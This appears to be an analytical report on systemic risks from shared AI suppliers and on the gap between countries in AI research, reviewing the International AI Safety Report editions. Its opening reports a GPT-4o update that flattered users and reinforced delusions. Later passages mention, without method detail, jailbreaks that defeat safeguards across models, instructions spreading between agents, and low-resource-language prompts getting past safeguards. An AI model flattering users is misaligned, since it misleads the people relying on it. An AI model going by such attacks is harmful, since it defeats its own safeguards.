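In a well-documented case in 2025, OpenAI updated its widely used model GPT-4o to be more agreeable, and many users found that it had begun to flatter them and even reinforce delusions. OpenAI reversed the update a week later. Because the company ran the model centrally, both the fault and the fix reached many people quickly.

The larger outages of 2025 began outside the models. On 20 October, a fault in the system that directs traffic to an Amazon database service in Virginia disrupted Snapchat, the AI search company Perplexity and Lloyds Bank in Britain. On 18 November, an oversized file caused failures at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and many users lost access to ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. A business that kept one of these chatbots as a backup for the other could have lost both. Both disruptions were short, and neither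 resembled the collapse across several sectors that the 2025 Report describes.

Attacks that work on every system have done even less damage. Researchers have demonstrated prompts that defeat the safeguards of many models, and malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to another. As of July 2026, Trout and colleagues knew of no such attack that had persisted or caused a major loss. They attribute this partly to developers replacing much of the technology every few months, which removes old weaknesses.

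### Banks and the gap in the evidence

Financial regulators take the danger seriously, partly because they have dealt with similar dependence on cloud companies. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) reviews their work. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee identified reliance on a few suppliers of models and infrastructure as a potential source of systemic risk. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, reached similar conclusions. In a British survey published in November 2024, about three quarters of financial firms were already using AI. Foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt for many purposes, accounted for only about a sixth of uses, so dependence on them was still limited.

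Shelby argues that most rules for AI address whether a model is accurate, fair and well documented, but a bank also needs to know whether it can keep operating without that model. Even a trustworthy model can be impossible to replace. British regulators require financial firms to set a limit on how much disruption each important service can tolerate, and to show that they can stay within it. But a limit measured in hours of downtime does not cover a model that keeps running while its answers get worse. For example, if a lender starts lending to a new group of customers, its credit model may misjudge them for months while every monitor shows that the service is working.

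Britain can also supervise suppliers directly. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury may designate a company as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the financial system. Shelby reports that major AI and cloud companies are expected to be among those designated.

Regulators lack a way to estimate how far a failure would spread. The 2025 Report identified this evidence gap, which was still largely open in July 2026. Trout and colleagues found no systematic record of how many AI agents depend on the same model providers, clouds or data sources. Insurers have modelled cloud outages for years, so they have a starting point for that part of the problem. For AI, they would need to define what counts as an event, trace which organisations depend on the failed part, and produce loss estimates that a reader could check, such as the worst loss to expect in a hundred years. Without such models,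 insurers exclude large outages at model providers from their policies or limit cover to tens of millions of dollars. The study's lead author works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in more such research, but insurers' reluctance to cover the risk is evidence that they can't yet price it.

### Standards and the system around the model

The 2025 Report suggests technical standards, audits and reporting requirements, which mainly make each model less likely to fail. If certification cut the failure rate of the ten banks' shared model from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of all ten failing together would also fall tenfold, but the banks would be no better prepared for such a failure.

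*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a response to the 2025 Report, argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and procedures around a model, and that a reliable component is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Weather forecasts in aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because crews receive new measurements and train for sudden changes. A highly accurate facial recognition system can do great harm if someone uses it to persecute a group. Dobbe concludes that product standards will never be enough by themselves, and that some critical services should use simpler models instead of general-purpose AI.

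This criticism applies well to single points of failure, although Dobbe does not discuss them separately. Whether an outage becomes a disaster depends on whether a hospital can go back to paper records, and no test of the model can show that. But the reliability of a component matters more when thousands of organisations share it, because one improvement protects them all. The 2025 Report also recognises the need for system safety, though it focuses mostly on technical methods.

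Standards differ in how much they demand. The international standard ISO 42001 has no specific requirement on false statements by AI agents, while AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires particular safeguards and tests by an outside party. Detailed rules give stronger assurance but go out of date sooner. They could also make systems more alike. If every developer adopts the same safeguard, an attacker who learns to defeat it in one system could defeat it in the others.

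Incident reporting does more to close the evidence gap. An AI agent can appear to work normally while producing plausible errors, so outsiders may not learn of a failure unless the company discloses it. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report some serious incidents, but much of the information will go only to the authorities. Trout and colleagues want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents, and they want insurers to build a shared database.

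### Backups and better security

Backup suppliers are the most direct answer to dependence on one model, but they need spare capacity and have to run on separate infrastructure. If three equal providers share the market and one fails, each of the others has to handle 50% more work at once and may fail in turn. A backup also has to suit the task, because a bank that has tested its procedures on one model can't assume another will behave the same way.

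A large provider may also be safer than the many small ones it replaces. It can afford more security staff and can fix a centrally run model for every customer at once, whereas people who have downloaded an open-weight model must each update their own copy. The leading cloud companies have had few outages, all short, but Trout and colleagues do not think model providers have yet earned the same confidence.

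Suppose the ten banks replace their separate models, each with a 1% chance of failure, with a shared one that has a 0.1% chance. The expected number of failures falls from 0.1 to 0.01, but the chance that all ten banks fail together rises from almost nothing to 0.1%. The banks are still better off on average unless a joint failure does more than 100 times as much damage as a failure at one bank. It almost certainly wouldn't if the model is a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours. It might if the model approves payments, because customers can turn to another bank when one stops making payments, but not when all ten do.

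## The gap between countries in AI research and development

Most countries have no leading AI developer of their own. Their banks and hospitals can keep a second supplier ready, but both suppliers will usually be foreign. The 2025 Report calls the underlying gap the "AI R&D divide", and the Interim Report calls it, more loosely, the "global AI divide". The 2026 Report still contains useful figures on it.

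### Developers, users and the internet

The R&D divide between countries can be wide even when market concentration among firms is low. If a hundred American companies of equal size made all the world's AI models, the market would score only 100 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, but no other country would have a developer.

The 2025 Report also distinguishes the R&D divide from the digital divide, which is unequal access to information and communication technology, especially the internet. Poor internet access holds researchers back, but good access alone does not close the R&D divide. Most Europeans are online, yet Europe produced only two notable AI models in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute.

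The gap in AI use differs from the gap in R&D. The 2026 Report gives estimates, based largely on Microsoft Windows data, that over half of working-age people in Singapore use AI, compared with under 10% in many poorer countries. Singapore does not appear in Stanford HAI's chart of the main countries that produced notable models in 2025, but it has 109.5 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, compared with 64.8 in the United States. The 2025 Report's definition of "R&D" covers both building leading models, where Singapore is behind, and having researchers, where it is ahead relative to its population.

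ETV Bharat, an Indian news outlet, cites AI Index figures showing that over 80% of employees in Nigeria use AI at work at least semi-regularly, compared with 58% worldwide. The share of all Nigerians who use AI could still be low, because a survey of employees leaves out everyone without a formal job.

China belongs with the United States on this measure because it also has leading developers. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, and by March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rivals. Chinese competition makes the world market less concentrated, but countries such as Kenya and Peru still have no leading developer.

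Both earlier editions also describe a gap between large AI companies and university laboratories, which the Interim Report calls the "compute divide". The 2025 Report treats this gap as the clearest sign of unequal access to compute. But it is weak evidence of a gap between countries, because universities can be short of chips even in the United States, which has more than any other country.

### National shares of AI models

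The three editions give the American share of AI models as 54%, then 56%, then 64.5%. These figures do not form a single series, so they do not establish a steady rise.

| Year | What the figure counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Large language and multimodal models, possibly by author | 54% | Not given |
| 2023 | Notable models | 56% | Not given |
| 2024 | Notable models, early count | 64.5% | 24.2% |
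| 2025 | Notable models, calculated from 50 and 30 out of 95 | 52.6% | 31.6% |

The 2022 figure of 54% covers language models and multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* presents it as a share of models. However, Silicon Republic's *Industry has overtaken academia in AI dominance, report claims*, citing the same index, says that over half of the researchers behind these models worked at American institutions and nearly 22% at British ones. If the 54% counts researchers, a model with fifty authors counted ten times as much as a model with five.

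The later figures count "notable" models, which Epoch AI selects by hand. A model qualifies if, for example, it advances the state of the art, has over 1,000 citations or cost more than $1 million to train. The 2025 Report calls them notable general-purpose models, but none of these criteria requires a model to be general-purpose. The 56% corresponds to 61 American models in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024).

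For 2024, Bengio and colleagues attribute 64.5% of models to the United States, 24.2% to China and 12.3% to the rest of the world, which adds up to 101%. The last figure is probably a misprint for 11.3%, because the first two shares match 40 and 15 models out of 62, which leaves seven.

Epoch AI also keeps adding older models to its database, so the 2026 AI Index lists 98 notable models for 2024 instead of 62. According to Stanford HAI, releases fell in every major region between 2024 and 2025. China had 30 in 2025, so its revised 2024 total must be above 30, at least twice its earlier count. This recount probably explains most of the apparent jump in China's share between 2024 and 2025.

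Both counts still support the 2025 Report's main claim, since the United States and China together produced over 80% of notable models in 2025. They are weaker evidence of which country is gaining. The index also counts a model once for each country where it has an author, so some models appear twice.

### Chips and data centres

The Interim Report put the price of an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, at $15,000. The 2025 Report gives $20,000 to $30,000 as of November 2024. Neither edition explains the difference, which may reflect different sellers or discounts as much as a change in price. At the later price, a developer would pay $200 million to $300 million for 10,000 chips, before paying for a building or electricity. A university group that needed eight would pay $160,000 to $240,000. Cost therefore rules out training a leading model in most countries but still allows some AI research.

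The 2025 Report suggests that custom chips from large technology companies could widen access by reducing dependence on Nvidia. Google and Amazon now supply much of the computing capacity that Nvidia does not. But a country that rents their chips through the cloud still depends on a large American company.

Data centres are at least as unevenly distributed as models. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identified 13.8 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity in 2024. The United States had 9.2 gigawatts of this, or 67%, and ten countries had 93%.

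Evidence that the gap has widened is less clear. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) uses a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and finds that the top 5% of countries held 58% of capacity in 1993 and 65% in 2023. But more countries have joined the list since 1993, so the top 5% may now include more countries. The list also covers scientific machines better than private AI clusters.

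A data centre inside a country's borders may still belong to a foreign company. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of these projects but accounted for 48% of the total investment and 56% of the investment in AI projects. Domestic operators accounted for only 19% of the AI investment, though another 25% could not be attributed.

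Africa has over 140 data centres, most of them in four countries. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) reports that the continent's reliance on clouds in Europe and the United States means slower connections, higher costs and disputes over which country's law governs the data. Unreliable electricity discourages companies from building more data centres. Microsoft has announced a $1 billion initiative in Kenya that includes a data-centre campus. According to the 2025 Report, such projects are likely to improve access to compute but do little to narrow the R&D divide.

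### Talent and ghost work

The United States has the largest share of elite AI researchers and attracts more of them than any other country. Most English-language university courses in AI are in the United States, Britain and Canada. The 2025 Report argues that researchers elsewhere often need to move to a leading country to advance, which takes talent from places that already have little.

The International AI Safety Report cites a 263% increase in India's concentration of skilled AI talent since 2016 as a sign of improvement. This increase doesn't show how high the concentration is now, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.363% of workers would also be a 263% increase. Having AI skills is also different from doing research that advances the field.

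In 2025, Stanford HAI counted 50,460 AI authors and inventors in India, second to 220,520 in the United States, in a dataset that excludes China, but this was only about 3.5 per 100,000 Indians. India also had the largest net outflow, at 16.9 on a 12-month rolling average. If this is a monthly figure, India lost about 200 people over the year, or 0.4% of the total, so emigration explains little of India's gap with the leading countries in that year. The American net inflow fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0, which suggests that the United States has become less attractive to AI authors and inventors.

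Poorer countries take part in AI development, often through "ghost work", the mostly hidden labour of collecting, cleaning and labelling data, rating models' answers and moderating content. Technology companies hire intermediaries, which look for workers in countries with lower wages. The jobs bring income, but many are insecure and offer little chance of promotion. Some workers have to look at graphic material, which can cause post-traumatic stress disorder.

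The two earlier editions document these conditions but explain less clearly how ghost work contributes to the R&D divide. One plausible explanation is that the workers improve models without gaining the skills or ownership they would need to build their own. The work may also disappear. Bengio and colleagues note that developers increasingly use artificially generated data, which reduces the labour needed to refine a model.

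### The harms of depending on others

Researchers who cannot afford to train a large model have to adapt one from abroad, rent foreign compute or find partners in richer countries. The 2025 Report warns that this limits what they can study and publish. The Interim Report adds the concern that models used worldwide mainly reflect the values and goals of large Western companies.

There is better evidence that models serve some people badly. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. Another tested 83 languages and found much weaker performance in those with non-Latin scripts or little digital text. Prompts in uncommon languages can also get past a model's safeguards, so poor coverage of those languages can be a safety problem even for people who do not speak them.

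A local developer would not automatically solve this. An Ethiopian company would face the same shortage of digital text in Amharic, though it would have a stronger reason to collect more.

The claim that the R&D divide will increase inequality is harder to establish. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income ones. They also warn that companies may automate services they now outsource to poorer countries. But both effects depend largely on who uses AI and which jobs it replaces. Singapore can benefit from imported models, and having a domestic developer would not necessarily save a country's call centres. The profits from selling AI depend more directly on where developers are based.

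### Do the remedies work?

The 2025 Report states that attempts to close the R&D divide "have not been successful", but in the same list of key points it notes a lack of evidence on whether possible remedies work. These statements are compatible only if the first means that the gap still exists. A training programme, for example, may have made the gap smaller than it would otherwise have been, but nobody can tell without a comparison. The report also says that many efforts still need considerable money and time, so it is too early to count them as failures.

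The International AI Safety Report also uses a demanding test of success. Technology companies have funded AI training across Africa, Asia and Latin America, and the report finds no evidence that this helps countries produce significant models. But a course could teach people to adapt models for local hospitals without leading to a model on Epoch AI's list. On infrastructure, the report leaves open whether new computers would attract skilled people or sit unused for lack of them. If a country needs both computers and skilled people, a programme that provides only one could fail even though a combined programme would work.

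*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists scientific supercomputers, private clusters and commercial cloud regions by country. It includes the American National AI Research Resource pilot and LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. For Thailand and the Philippines, it records announcements by private firms. The inventory shows where machines are, but not whether they led to more research.

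Even the richest government spends little on AI compared with private investors. The policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts American public spending on AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, compared with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. Public programmes can give researchers useful access to compute, but they are unlikely to bring a poorer country to the frontier of AI development.

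### What countries agreed in New Delhi

The divide was a central subject of the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The resulting New Delhi Declaration describes the aim of helping all countries to "develop, adopt and deploy AI". Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed it. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration, but it is not binding.

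Governments also produced a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which promotes affordable access to basic AI resources and support for local innovation. The charter is voluntary too, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as bringing a lot of investment but few binding commitments.

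India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India had secured over $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*. If companies fulfil these commitments, India may catch up with the leading countries while moving further ahead of poorer ones. Who owns the new data centres will affect how much control India gains.

### Open-weight models and dependence

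Open-weight models are a cheaper way to narrow the divide, because researchers can adapt them to a local language and run them on their own machines. Bengio and colleagues say the benefits are particularly large for people with fewer resources. They also describe distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger model's answers. Some researchers have used it to produce highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples.

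The 2025 Report argues that users are still dependent, because most open-weight models come from countries with strong digital infrastructure. These models may handle other languages badly, and their licences can restrict what researchers do with them. But some licences are less restrictive than others. According to Stanford HAI, "open weights (unrestricted)" was the second most common form of release among notable models in 2025.

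Users also depend less on the developer of a downloaded model than on the provider of an online service, since a university can keep using its copy even if the developer closes. But the university still needs chips to run the model, and it can't control whether the developer releases the next version. The best open-weight models now come from China, so many users have switched from an American supplier to a Chinese one or gained a choice between the two.

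Open-weight models narrow the divide more if adapting an existing model counts as research and development. A Nigerian laboratory that adapts a Chinese model to understand Yoruba is doing research that it could not have done otherwise. However, the adapted model will not add to Nigeria's count of notable models unless it meets one of Epoch AI's criteria.
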